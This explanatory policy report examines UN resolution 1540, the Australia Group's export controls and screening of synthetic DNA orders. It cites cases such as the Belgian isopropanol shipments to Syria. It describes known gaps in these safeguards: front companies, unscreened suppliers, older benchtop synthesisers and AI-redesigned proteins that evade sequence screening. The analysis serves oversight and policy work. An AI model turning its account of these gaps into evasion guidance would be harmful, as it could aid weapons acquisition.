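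The sponsors replied that existing treaties left a gap and that a new one would take too long. The British delegate said that urgent measures should not wait for negotiations that might never succeed. This was a fair point, since the BWC's verification protocol had collapsed less than three years earlier. On sovereignty, the French delegate explained that the Council would set the goals and leave each state to choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. Britain and the United States added that the resolution did not authorise enforcement, which would need a new Council decision. The final text also leaves members' rights and duties under the existing treaties unchanged.

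These assurances won Pakistan's vote. Explaining that vote, Pakistan maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" but accepted that specific legislation would remain a national matter. The Pakistan Mission to the UN reproduces the explanation in *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

India described the Council's action accurately. Nearly all earlier Chapter VII resolutions had responded to a particular conflict or act. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the September 11 attacks, was the first to impose general rules on all states without limits of time or place, and resolution 1540 was the second. Even Spain, one of the sponsors, told the meeting that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". It is harder to say whether the Charter permits this. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst thought that states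 had to treat the resolution as valid unless an international court agreed to review it and ruled otherwise.

The dispute has not prevented cooperation. Indonesia and Cuba repeated the complaints about legitimacy in 2007, but India now runs an annual training course on the resolution with the UN. More than 20 officials from nine Asian and African countries attended in February 2026, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter for the people who carry out the resolution.

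### Why "appropriate" and "effective" have no definition

The resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws and controls but defines neither word, largely because of the compromise of April 2004. India and Pakistan would have rejected a detailed standard as outside legislation, and the sponsors had promised to leave the details to governments. Countries' industries and legal systems also differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all, a problem familiar from the BWC.

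A government with no law has plainly failed, but because the wording is vague, a government with a weak law can say that it considers the law appropriate, and there is no agreed text to contradict it. The Stimson Center reports that many people have questioned the two words, although model laws and shared examples have brought views closer together. In 2011 the Council asked its committee to consider writing a technical guide. The committee approved its first, a voluntary guide on export controls, in September 2025.

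### Reports, matrices and offers of help

The Council set up a committee of all its members, usually called the 1540 Committee, to track how governments carry out the resolution. It was meant to last no more than two years, but the Council has repeatedly extended it, most recently until November 2032. A Group of Experts supports the committee.

Each government sends a first report on the measures it has taken or plans to take. The committee records them in a matrix, a table that compares the country's laws and enforcement measures with the resolution's requirements, with separate entries for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The matrix helps officials see what their country lacks, but it exaggerates compliance. De La Gasca told UNICRI that the committee credits a requirement once a state has taken at least one relevant measure. A country that regulates only a small part of a subject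 can therefore receive credit for the whole subject. The OPCW's score for chemical weapons laws, by contrast, distinguishes between full and partial legislation.

Governments that need help can ask the committee to match them with a donor. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025), 46 states and 20 international organisations had offered assistance by November 2025, but the committee received only five new requests that year. A shortage of offers is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Some governments may lack the staff to work out what they need and write a request, and others may not consider the subject urgent.

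The committee also encourages governments to write voluntary action plans, and by the same date 39 states had submitted 48. Costa Rica has been preparing its plan since 2025. In April 2026 Germany paid for a two-day workshop at which more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions turned the Costa Rican government's priorities into proposed measures. The logistics company DHL explained there how it screens shipments and customers. Much of the benefit of these plans may come from such meetings, because customs officers, health officials and diplomats each administer part of the resolution and may seldom have discussed it together.

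Peer review is voluntary too. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan examined one another's measures at a meeting in Dushanbe in August 2017. The Stimson Center finds that states ask for such reviews less often than under narrower agreements, such as those on nuclear security.

### No inspections, rankings or penalties

The committee has no inspectors and cannot enter a laboratory or a port. Its experts may not approach a government without an invitation. According to the Stimson Center, the experts also may not tell a government how best to carry out the resolution, and the committee has no systematic way to assess risk. All the requirements formally have equal weight. A state with a busy port and weak customs checks therefore faces the same list as a small island state without a chemical industry, and the committee does not tell either one which gap is the most dangerous.

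The sponsors chose this design when they promised cooperation without coercion. New Zealand supported the resolution but called it a stopgap, because it thought a proper verification system would be very hard to build through the Security Council. The committee decides by consensus, so a single member can block criticism of itself or an ally. The Council could still punish a state through a separate resolution, but any permanent member could veto it, as Russia did over chemical weapons in Syria.

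The absence of penalties is defensible when a government is short of specialists, because a penalty would not help it draft a statute and the threat of one might make its reports less honest. That reasoning does not apply to a government that understands its duties and tolerates traffickers anyway. Such a government can file a report, name a contact person and attend a workshop without changing anything.

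### The record since 2004

Reporting has gone well by UN standards. More than 160 states had reported by 2009, and in 2016 only 17 had not. Further progress seems harder. The committee's 2022 comprehensive review found eight states without a first report. The number was still eight in March 2026, with 185 reports received, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council.

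The number of national contact points rose from 94 to 137 between the 2016 and 2022 reviews, and to 157 by March 2026, but their usefulness depends on the officials who fill the role. In a 2020 survey, the Stimson Center reached the contact points of 105 countries and received 34 replies. Many of those who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unsure of their role.

The 2022 review concluded that full implementation was still a long-term task and that progress varied with countries' industries and resources. Shortages of money and technical expertise were among the main constraints. The 2016 review had reached much the same conclusion. By March 2026, 22 years after the Council required every state to control exports of weapons-related goods, only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had passed national export control laws.

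In March 2026 the committee had only six of its nine experts, and the Council had not yet appointed a chair for the year. The committee must currently approve the experts' proposals, and any member can block one. The United States wants the experts to have less supervision, while Russia insists that they work under the committee's strict direction.

The argument became more heated in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. The American delegate accused Russia of keeping experts away from training events and conferences, including a forum on national laws under the BWC. Russia replied that "control and oversight" were not the committee's job and that nobody should use the resolution to interfere in a state's internal affairs. The United States also blamed China for preventing agreement on a 2025 work programme. It said China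 had spread false claims that export controls harm ordinary trade. China rejected the charge and said developing countries were entitled to technology for peaceful use.

Each side's position has some basis in the 2004 bargain. The sponsors promised that the committee would be cooperative, which supports Russia's reading. But the committee also promised help, and experts can give little if they are not allowed to attend workshops. The members agreed on a programme for 2026, though MacNaughtan told the Council that objections were still keeping experts from regional and specialist events.

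The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027, a deadline the Council set when it renewed the committee's mandate, again by a unanimous vote (United Nations, 2022). The committee has begun updating the matrices and has asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. South Korea has suggested that the committee also reconsider the matrix template, which dates from 2017, in light of newer technology.

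### Did the resolution produce the laws?

Countries have passed many laws on these weapons since 2004, and people close to the resolution give it much of the credit. Mihnea Motoc, the Romanian ambassador who first chaired the committee, told UNICRI that the committee's work had considerably increased compliance and brought national laws closer together. He is not a neutral witness, and governments had other reasons to legislate in those years. The OPCW was pressing its members to pass chemical weapons laws, the European Union was adding non-proliferation clauses to its foreign policy, and the September 11 attacks had alarmed governments everywhere. Singapore's law on strategic goods took effect in January 2003, more than a year before the resolution, and Pakistan told the Council before the vote that it was already improving its export controls.

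Better evidence would come from laws that only the resolution plainly requires, such as rules on financing or on goods in transit, or from countries outside the conventions. If those laws became common soon after 2004, the resolution would deserve much of the credit. A count of chemical weapons statutes cannot isolate the resolution's effect, because a country could have passed the same statute to comply with the CWC. The matrices could also show an increase partly because governments got better at finding and reporting existing laws.

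The link is more direct in Lebanon. Bilal Nsouli, who heads its commission on weapons of mass destruction, told UNICRI that responsibility for the resolution used to get lost among ministries, some of which did not understand what it required of them. At the end of 2018 the prime minister merged two bodies into a commission with members from 24 directorates, institutions and ministries, and gave it an explicit mandate to carry out the resolution. Lebanon probably would not have written that mandate without the resolution. But the mandate came more than fourteen years after the Council declared the matter urgent, and the merger was partly due to concern about duplicated work.

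The effect on enforcement is much less certain, because neither the figures for reports and contact points nor the OPCW's score measures it. Nsouli said Lebanon had good laws in some areas but lacked training and technical capacity, and that traders could hold imported chemicals for a year or two without a proper national inventory. Officials from Japan and the Philippines made a similar point at a forum in Manila in March 2026, arguing that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to measure success.

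The number of attacks does not show whether the resolution helped. Attacks began to decline before it was adopted, and it applied to every country at once, so there is no group of countries without it to compare against. The resolution could not help in the parts of Iraq and Syria that the Islamic State held, and nobody has shown how often it has helped where governments are in control.

The resolution is most likely to have improved enforcement where it gave a willing official the authority to demand a budget or a law. That authority is not enough to catch a disguised buyer. South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, told the Council in 2004 that a terrorist organisation would use a front company, as Aum Shinrikyo had done, to apply for a controlled item, so the licensing officer would need to know who was behind the application. Kumalo thought this information could come only from shared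 intelligence. The resolution requires every state to control exports, but it does not expressly require any state to warn another about a suspicious customer.

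## The Australia Group: export controls by agreement among suppliers

The Australia Group, a club of exporting countries, coordinates export licensing for chemicals, organisms and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its members were already warning one another about suspicious customers when the Security Council adopted resolution 1540. The Group had 42 member countries, plus the European Union, when it met in Paris in June 2026 (Australia Group, 2026). It has no charter, and its members make no legally binding commitments to one another. Each government applies the agreed rules through its own law and decides every licence application itself.

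### Iraq's suppliers

In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought at least some of the ingredients through ordinary trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Several governments responded with export controls, but the controls differed from country to country and buyers soon tried to evade them. Australia proposed a meeting to make the controls consistent, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

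The scale of Iraq's purchases became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors identified 207 companies from 21 countries that had contributed to its chemical weapons programme. Abe (2015) writes in *Contemporary Challenge of Chemical Non-Proliferation and International Law* that many companies in developed countries had helped Iraq and Libya intentionally. *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, a retrospective from the Indian defence institute IDSA, reports that the textile industry heavily used one ingredient of Iraq's mustard gas at the time, so other companies could have missed the warning signs.

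The members extended their controls to biological agents in the early 1990s. For its first 17 years, the Group was concerned with governments like Iraq's. It did not formally address terrorists and other private groups until June 2002, as the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* explains.

### Control lists and catch-all controls

The Australia Group publishes five common control lists, which cover chemical weapons ingredients, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Its *Export Control List* (2025) for ingredients has 91 entries, at least 25 of which do not appear in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The equipment lists include reactors, pumps, valves and fermenters, which factories routinely buy for legitimate uses. Listed items can still be sold, but the exporter has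 to obtain a licence.

The CWC also has trade rules, but they depend mainly on whether the destination country has joined the treaty. Abe explains that members may not send Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-member, apart from some dilute or retail products, and must normally get an end-use certificate before sending it Schedule 3 chemicals. Since almost every state has joined, these rules affect very few destinations.

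Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), licensing officers consider whether the parties have a history of secret purchasing, whether the stated use makes sense and what part any broker plays. They also consider whether the end user can store the item securely and whether terrorists might get hold of it. Before approving a sale, the exporting government should be satisfied that the buyer won't re-export the item, or that any re-export will need that government's consent or be subject to similar controls. It should refuse the sale if it judges that the item is meant for a weapon or that there is a significant risk of diversion.

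An exporter may need a licence even for an unlisted item. Under the Group's catch-all rule, adopted in 2002, a government must require a licence if it has told the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who is aware of such a purpose must report it, and the government then decides whether to require a licence. The rule brings the general purpose criterion into trade law, but it works only if someone knows or suspects what the buyer intends.

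Countries also differed in what they had to show about an exporter's knowledge. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, found that some governments had to show that the exporter definitely knew about the weapons use, while others, including the United States, had to show only that the exporter had known or suspected. Even American officials found such cases hard to detect and prosecute.

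### Refusal notices and the "no undercut" rule

When a member refuses a licence for a listed item, it is supposed to notify the others. A member that then receives an application for an essentially identical sale must consult the government that refused before approving it, but may still approve the sale afterwards. This is meant to stop a buyer from trying one country after another until one approves.

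The guidelines define "essentially identical" narrowly, as the same chemical or organism, or similar equipment, going to the same consignee. On a plain reading, a buyer can avoid the rule by ordering through a new front company, although an alert official might recognise the order from the earlier notice. Refusals under catch-all controls do not trigger the duty to consult, and members are only encouraged to share information about them.

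The system also depends on governments sending the notices. GAO found that the United States had failed to report 27 refusals to the Group between 1996 and 2001, including some for exports to Syria. The State Department argued that it had no duty to report them because it had refused the licences for other reasons, but the Group's secretariat disagreed. Australia, France and Japan sometimes discouraged companies from applying, which left no formal refusal to report. Members also did not tell one another which sales they had approved, so it was hard to check whether anyone was breaking the rule. An American official told the auditors that members policed themselves and relied on trust.

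The audit is old, and the Group may have improved its paperwork since 2002, when paper copies still went out weekly. But the 2015 guidelines do not require members to report approvals either.

### An application from start to finish

Suppose a trading company in a country outside the Group orders a fermenter on the Group's list from an American manufacturer. If the manufacturer is unsure whether its model is listed, it can ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 14 days to answer. The manufacturer then applies for a licence, naming the buyer, the final user and the intended use.

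BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the American rules as they stood in March 2026, gives the bureau nine days from registering an application to complete a first review. In that time it checks that the manufacturer has classified the fermenter correctly and asks for any missing documents. It can then decide the case or refer it to other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State. The Shield, an interagency group chaired by the State Department, discusses chemical and biological cases. According to BIS, officials consider whether the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons.

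Officials check the trading company against watch lists and intelligence, and they can arrange an inspection of the final user. They would also consult any member of the Group that had refused the same sale. The other departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and if one misses the deadline, BIS assumes it does not object. Disagreements go through as many as three committees and can reach the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent checking the buyer and consulting foreign governments.

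If BIS approves the application, the licence covers only the fermenter, parties and use described in it, and is void if the manufacturer lied. American officials may visit the user after delivery. If BIS intends to refuse, it writes to the manufacturer, giving its reasons as far as national security allows, and the manufacturer has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the manufacturer has another 45 days to appeal. In 2002 the United States told other governments about a refusal only after the appeal was over or the exporter had given up, so the buyer had weeks to try suppliers elsewhere.

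GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the departments reviewing applications still lacked easy access to all the relevant information, which was spread over several computer systems. It also found that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting those departments. The part of BIS that reviews licences had 218 funded positions in 2024, one more than in 2013, although its work had grown to include firearms, new restrictions on Russia and advanced chips for AI.

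### Transfers by email and telephone

Since 2002 the Group's members have also agreed to control intangible transfers of weapons-related technology, including by email, telephone and fax. A company might therefore need a licence to send a foreign client instructions for growing bacteria, as well as to export a fermenter. Under American rules, a licence to share technology with a foreign company generally also covers the foreign nationals among its permanent staff, so officials must consider who will learn the technology as well as where it will be sent.

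Customs officers cannot inspect emails at the border the way they inspect crates, so these controls rely on companies and universities to train their staff, recognise sensitive information and ask before sending it. Investigators can search messages later, but usually only once they have a reason to suspect someone. The rules can therefore influence an established exporter with a compliance department, but they are unlikely to stop an expert who wants to help a terrorist group by phone from home. In June 2026, the members were still discussing how to enforce the rules.

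### Did the controls slow state programmes?

Non-proliferation experts told GAO that the Group had raised the cost of a chemical weapons programme by cutting off some suppliers and forcing buyers to use less efficient methods. GAO accepted this but could not separate the Group's effect from that of sanctions, diplomacy and treaties. The US government also had no agreed criteria for measuring the Group's effect.

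Syria is a better-documented case. *Syria's chemical weapons* (King's College London, 2013) used leaked American diplomatic cables and other public sources to examine how the country bought chemicals and equipment before it joined the CWC. Governments in the Group believed Syria could not make all its own ingredients. South Korea refused a licence for one in 2007, and Switzerland reportedly refused 14 applications for equipment from 1998 onwards. Some of the Syrian customers in the Swiss cases were bogus companies, and at least one of these had links to the government centre that ran the weapons programme.

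By 2008 Syria seemed to be importing simpler chemicals from which it could make the ingredients itself. Controls that made the ingredients harder to buy would explain this, but so would a desire for a more independent industry. Syria still acquired a large and varied arsenal, through illicit purchases and allegedly with help from Iran. The controls probably made the programme slower and more expensive, but they did not stop it.

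Middlemen have been part of this trade for decades. Tucker (2008), in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, used court records to reconstruct how the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq in the 1980s and the German Peter Walaschek supplied Iran. Tucker concluded that trafficking had continued despite much better export controls, and that its methods had not fundamentally changed.

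### The Belgian shipments to Syria

In February 2019 a criminal court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies and two managers over chemical exports to Syria. The case centred on isopropanol, a common solvent and disinfectant that can also be used to make sarin. Isopropanol is not on the Group's list, but the companies needed licences because European Union sanctions on Syria had required them for high-purity isopropanol since September 2013. The case is therefore evidence about export licensing in general more than about the Group's list.

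Journalists and researchers exposed the trade before the trial. Staff at Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, noticed Belgian exports in Comtrade, the UN's trade database. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) reported that customs officials accused the companies of making 24 unlicensed shipments of various chemicals to Syria and Lebanon between 2014 and 2016. Customs discovered the missing licences only after the goods had left. The companies said they had supplied the same private customers for more than ten years and had not known about the new rule. Belgian customs had no sign that anyone had used the isopropanol for sarin, and knew only of its use in the paint industry.

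The court imposed fines of more than €900,000 and suspended all but €200,000, according to *Belgium* (2019), a note on the case by the law firm Duane Morris. One manager received a suspended four-month sentence and the other a 12-month prison term. Duane Morris reports that a Rotterdam court was milder, giving a manager who had exported 128,000 litres of acetone to Syria a suspended three-month sentence and 180 hours of community service. The court acquitted the company because it had closed down before the prosecution began.

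These convictions show that prosecutors can punish a company that leaves invoices and customs forms behind, but they are much weaker evidence of how many shipments go unnoticed. Three campaign groups have also asked prosecutors in Belgium and Germany to investigate another shipment to Syria in 2014, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *German and Belgian Prosecutors Urged to Investigate Chemical Shipments to Syria*, though their complaint does not establish guilt.

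The trade data also suggest that one supplier's rules may have little effect. Comtrade recorded about 1,280 tonnes of isopropanol and a closely related alcohol going to Syria from 2014. Belgium was the only EU country still selling, and its 96 tonnes were less than a tenth of the total. More than half came from the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon, neither of which belongs to the Group. Syrian buyers could still obtain far more than the 133 tonnes of isopropanol that the country had destroyed under the CWC, though most of the imports probably went into paint and disinfectant.

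Such figures are approximate. Abe notes that even for the chemicals that CWC members must declare, the importing and exporting countries' figures disagreed in about 68 per cent of cases up to the end of 2012.

### Objections from outside the Group

Many developing countries regard the Group as a suppliers' cartel. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, argue that because they have already given up these weapons by joining the two conventions, they should not need permission from richer countries to buy ordinary technology, especially since the Biological Weapons Convention promises the "fullest possible" exchange for peaceful purposes. They also complain about admission, which according to the WTO requires every existing member's consent and an effective export control system. Critics outside the Group say that a rejection amounts to an accusation.

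The members reply that the same conventions forbid them to help anyone make weapons, and that they cannot comply without checking their exports. They also say that licensing makes trade easier, because a company will sell a sensitive item more readily if its government has vetted the buyer. In a 2002 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, they claimed that licensing "allows legitimate trade to expand unhampered by proliferation fears".

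The Australia Group is not a cartel, because its members give up sales. The complaint about unequal treatment has more substance. In 2023, for example, BIS dropped its chemical and biological licensing requirement for exports of certain pathogens and toxins to other members, while buyers elsewhere still needed a licence (BIS 2023).

It is hard to tell how much honest trade the Group prevents. GAO found 951 refusal notices in the combined records of the Group and three similar export control arrangements, a small number relative to world trade. But that count excludes companies that gave up after an informal warning or never applied. *Australia Group*, an Indian commentary, complained that the Group had "always searched for legitimacy", but India joined in 2018.

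A more serious practical problem is that non-members can supply the same goods. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* names companies and individuals in China, India and Russia as among Iran's main suppliers, although its information comes largely from American sanctions and may miss others. China and Russia control some of the items on the Group's lists but not all. Members publish the lists and encourage all countries to adopt them, and many non-members use them. In 2025 Albania and Montenegro became the first countries since Kazakhstan in 2015 to formally pledge to follow the Group's rules, but these three countries' pledges do not make up for China's absence from the Group.

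Critics also say that the lists lag behind science. Members have to agree on a change and then write it into national law, and GAO found at the time of its review that this second step took some members of such arrangements as long as a year. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*, the United States in 2024 put into effect an agreement to control machines that automatically assemble peptides, the short chains of amino acids that include some toxins. The members point to their regular reviews of new technology, which covered AI in 2026, and to the catch-all rule for anything they have missed. That rule is a reasonable answer if the exporter is suspicious, but sellers are least likely to recognise the dangers of new technology.

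### When the buyer and seller are in the same country

None of these controls applies to domestic sales. Aum Shinrikyo's front companies bought chemicals in Japan for use in Japan, so their suppliers did not need export licences.

Licensing officers have many chances to notice a state programme's bulk orders, but a small group's order for a few litres of a common chemical looks like any other small customer's. Export controls can still help if such a group has to buy a rare organism or machine abroad. They may also keep a hostile government's stockpile smaller, leaving less for others to steal. In 2002 the Australia Group's members added some items to the control lists that they thought terrorists would be more likely than states to seek. But there is no good evidence that the Group has stopped a small plot, and its effect on such plots is probably slight.

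Domestic controls can cover the purchases that export licensing misses. A ban on possession lets police act against a buyer without tracing a shipment across a border. Licensing and registration rules, such as Japan's for the most dangerous chemicals and the United States' for anthrax, require buyers to identify themselves to officials, who can check addresses and visit premises far more easily at home than abroad.

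A government that wants to control domestic sales has to choose which ones. It can reasonably require a licence for a nerve agent ingredient with few civilian uses. If it required one for every bottle of solvent or pool cleaner, officials would have too many applications to examine properly. The seller is the person most likely to notice that something is wrong with a purchase of a common product.

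## Screening orders for synthetic DNA: private suppliers as gatekeepers

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer, typically a university laboratory or a drug company, submits a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of the genetic code, and receives the molecule by post. Vaccine researchers depend on this service. But a few of the sequences a customer could order come from dangerous viruses or bacteria, or encode toxins, and the company can refuse to make them.

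Sellers of living microbes have long had a similar role. The United States tightened its rules on them after Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by post, but scientists have since shown they can rebuild a virus from synthetic DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. In a 2017 study, researchers used legally purchased DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not harm people. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, industry screening did not flag the orders because it looked only for regulated agents and toxins.

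Turning synthetic DNA into a virus takes the kind of practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked, so screening adds an obstacle to an already difficult process. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that AI models are on course to make the steps after purchase easier for novices. If they do, the purchase would become a more important point of control.

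### Checking the sequence and the customer

Software first compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. A close match to a dangerous sequence is called a "sequence of concern". Laboratories that develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need such sequences, so a match does not show bad intent. Under the general purpose criterion, whether a customer may lawfully hold the DNA depends on the customer's purpose.

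The company therefore has to consider who is buying. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, found that guidance published in 2024 and 2025 had converged on five practices. Companies should verify every customer's identity and look harder at orders that contain sequences of concern. For those orders, they should establish that both the customer and the planned use are legitimate. They should also identify the DNA's final recipient when a reseller or several organisations are involved.

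It is much less clear how much evidence is enough. A large public institute is easy to verify, while a new company with two employees may be honest but have little evidence to offer. Drawing on experience designing standard customer forms, Carter and colleagues report persistent ambiguity about due diligence and how to reach a decision. The British government's 2024 guidance is more specific on some points. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it tells companies to ask customers for updated information every 18 months and, for some regulated organisms, for proof that they may legally obtain the sequence.

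A company that remains suspicious of an order should refuse it and, where appropriate, report it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that finding out whether a malicious person placed the order is the government's job, because a company cannot search a house or seize a computer. The company's records may also discourage some buyers from ordering, as a culture collection's records discouraged Aum's leaders.

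### How screening spread without a treaty

In 2006 a journalist at The Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not adequately vetted the order. The same year, an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the government focus on the point where customers order DNA. Mehta and Hopkins write that companies began screening in the late 2000s, partly because they were concerned about misuse and partly to protect their reputations and prepare for regulation.

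The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body, turned these practices into a common protocol with rules on what counts as a match, how to handle a doubtful order and which records to keep. The protocol was meant partly to stop buyers from trying one company after another until one agreed to sell. The Australia Group's consultation rule addresses the same problem among governments.

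Official guidance came later, in 2010, when the US health department published the first by any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The guidance recommended that companies check their customers and compare orders with the government's lists of dangerous agents. The department's 2023 revision, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* introduces, added recommendations for customers and for makers of synthesis machines. Neither document was legally binding on companies.

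The International Organization for Standardization published a standard on synthetic DNA, ISO 20688-2, in 2024. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, point out that it covers double-stranded DNA but not RNA, which carries the genes of many viruses. As with other ISO standards, companies must follow it only if a law or contract requires them to.

Small companies may accept these standards but lack the staff to apply them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, provides free screening software and offers resources for checking customers. It also leads a consortium working to make screening standards consistent between countries.

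### Binding rules in late 2026

No law in force in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China requires every DNA company to screen every order. In most countries, the main legal pressure to screen comes from export controls. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that companies in more than 50 countries have long needed to screen orders to comply with these controls. However, regulators can penalise a company under them only for exporting dangerous sequences without a licence. As with chemicals, the controls do not cover domestic sales.

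The United States has the strictest rules of the four, but they depend on research funding. Starting in April 2025, a 2024 framework would have required federally funded laboratories to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.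 Under the old framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. The health department will now publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

A violation can end a university's funding immediately and bar it from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

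The American screening rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A malicious group is also unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the rules reach it only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Enforcement may also be underfunded. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the funds for the work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in the journal *Science*.

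Congress could extend screening to the whole market. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Companies would have to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has a bipartisan bill as well. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

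In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders. Member states would audit companies and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins give 2027 as the expected date of adoption.

Britain still relies on its 2024 screening guidance. Ministers were considering a screening law in August 2026, according to *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. China has no national screening guidance, although two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen orders.

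### How much of the market screens

The Arms Control Association cites a 2017 estimate by the IGSC that put its share of the global market at 80 per cent. The figure is old and comes from the industry. It also doesn't show what share of companies screen, because many small suppliers may together sell little. By 2024 the major companies commonly screened orders, but Mehta and Hopkins found that smaller ones did so inconsistently.

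Sentinel Bio, a funder in this field, wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add a test of quality, under which 90 per cent of companies should recognise sequences of concern in realistic trials. Such a test is useful because a company can truthfully report that it screens even if its software is poor.

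Even if the figure of 80 per cent is accurate, it is a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. Honest customers choose suppliers for price, quality or speed, so most of their orders go to companies that screen. An attacker would look for a company that does not screen, and would need to find only one.

### Where the checks are weak

Many of the companies without a duty to screen are in low- and middle-income countries. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that governments there have often not yet considered the security of DNA synthesis. Wealthier countries have gaps too. In the United States, some companies skip screening to save money, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

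Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier reviews each sequence before production. The new American policy requires new machines, but not existing ones, to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. In 王's account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. Peresson and Stadler suggest updating older machines where possible and having institutions check requests where it is not.

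Responsibility is also divided among many companies. Each supplier sees only the orders it receives, and a reseller may know more than the manufacturer about the final user. The American policy helps by having suppliers report flagged orders to federal authorities, which can compare reports from several suppliers. Sharing such information across borders is harder. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent them from exchanging information about suspicious customers, as it can between governments that license chemical exports.

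AI has exposed a weakness in the sequence check. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that existing screening tools did not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and that updating the tools greatly improved detection. The result supports using software that assesses what a sequence might do over software that only looks for known sequences. NIST has been developing tests for this ability. The customer check offers only limited protection against unfamiliar designs, because companies reserve their most careful questions for orders that the software has flagged.

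Some routes to a biological weapon do not involve a DNA order. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters already worked with the bacteria, and Gronvall notes that scientists can alter existing DNA without synthesising it. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

There is little evidence on how many attacks screening has prevented, because attacks with infectious agents are so rare. Screening is easier to justify as a precaution against a rare event that could be far worse than any past biological attack by a private group.

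### Why a careful company can lose business

A company that screens orders pays for software, specialists to review matches and staff to check customers. It may take longer to deliver and will sometimes turn away a sale. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and ship sooner. Most of the benefit of screening goes to the public, since a legitimate customer gets the same DNA from either company.

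The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security calls the cost of screening modest but argues that the market favours companies that do not screen. Even a modest cost can matter when customers compare prices for the same product. It is also harder on small companies, which have fewer orders to cover the cost of software and trained staff. Cloud companies would face the same problem if only some of them checked who was renting their AI chips.

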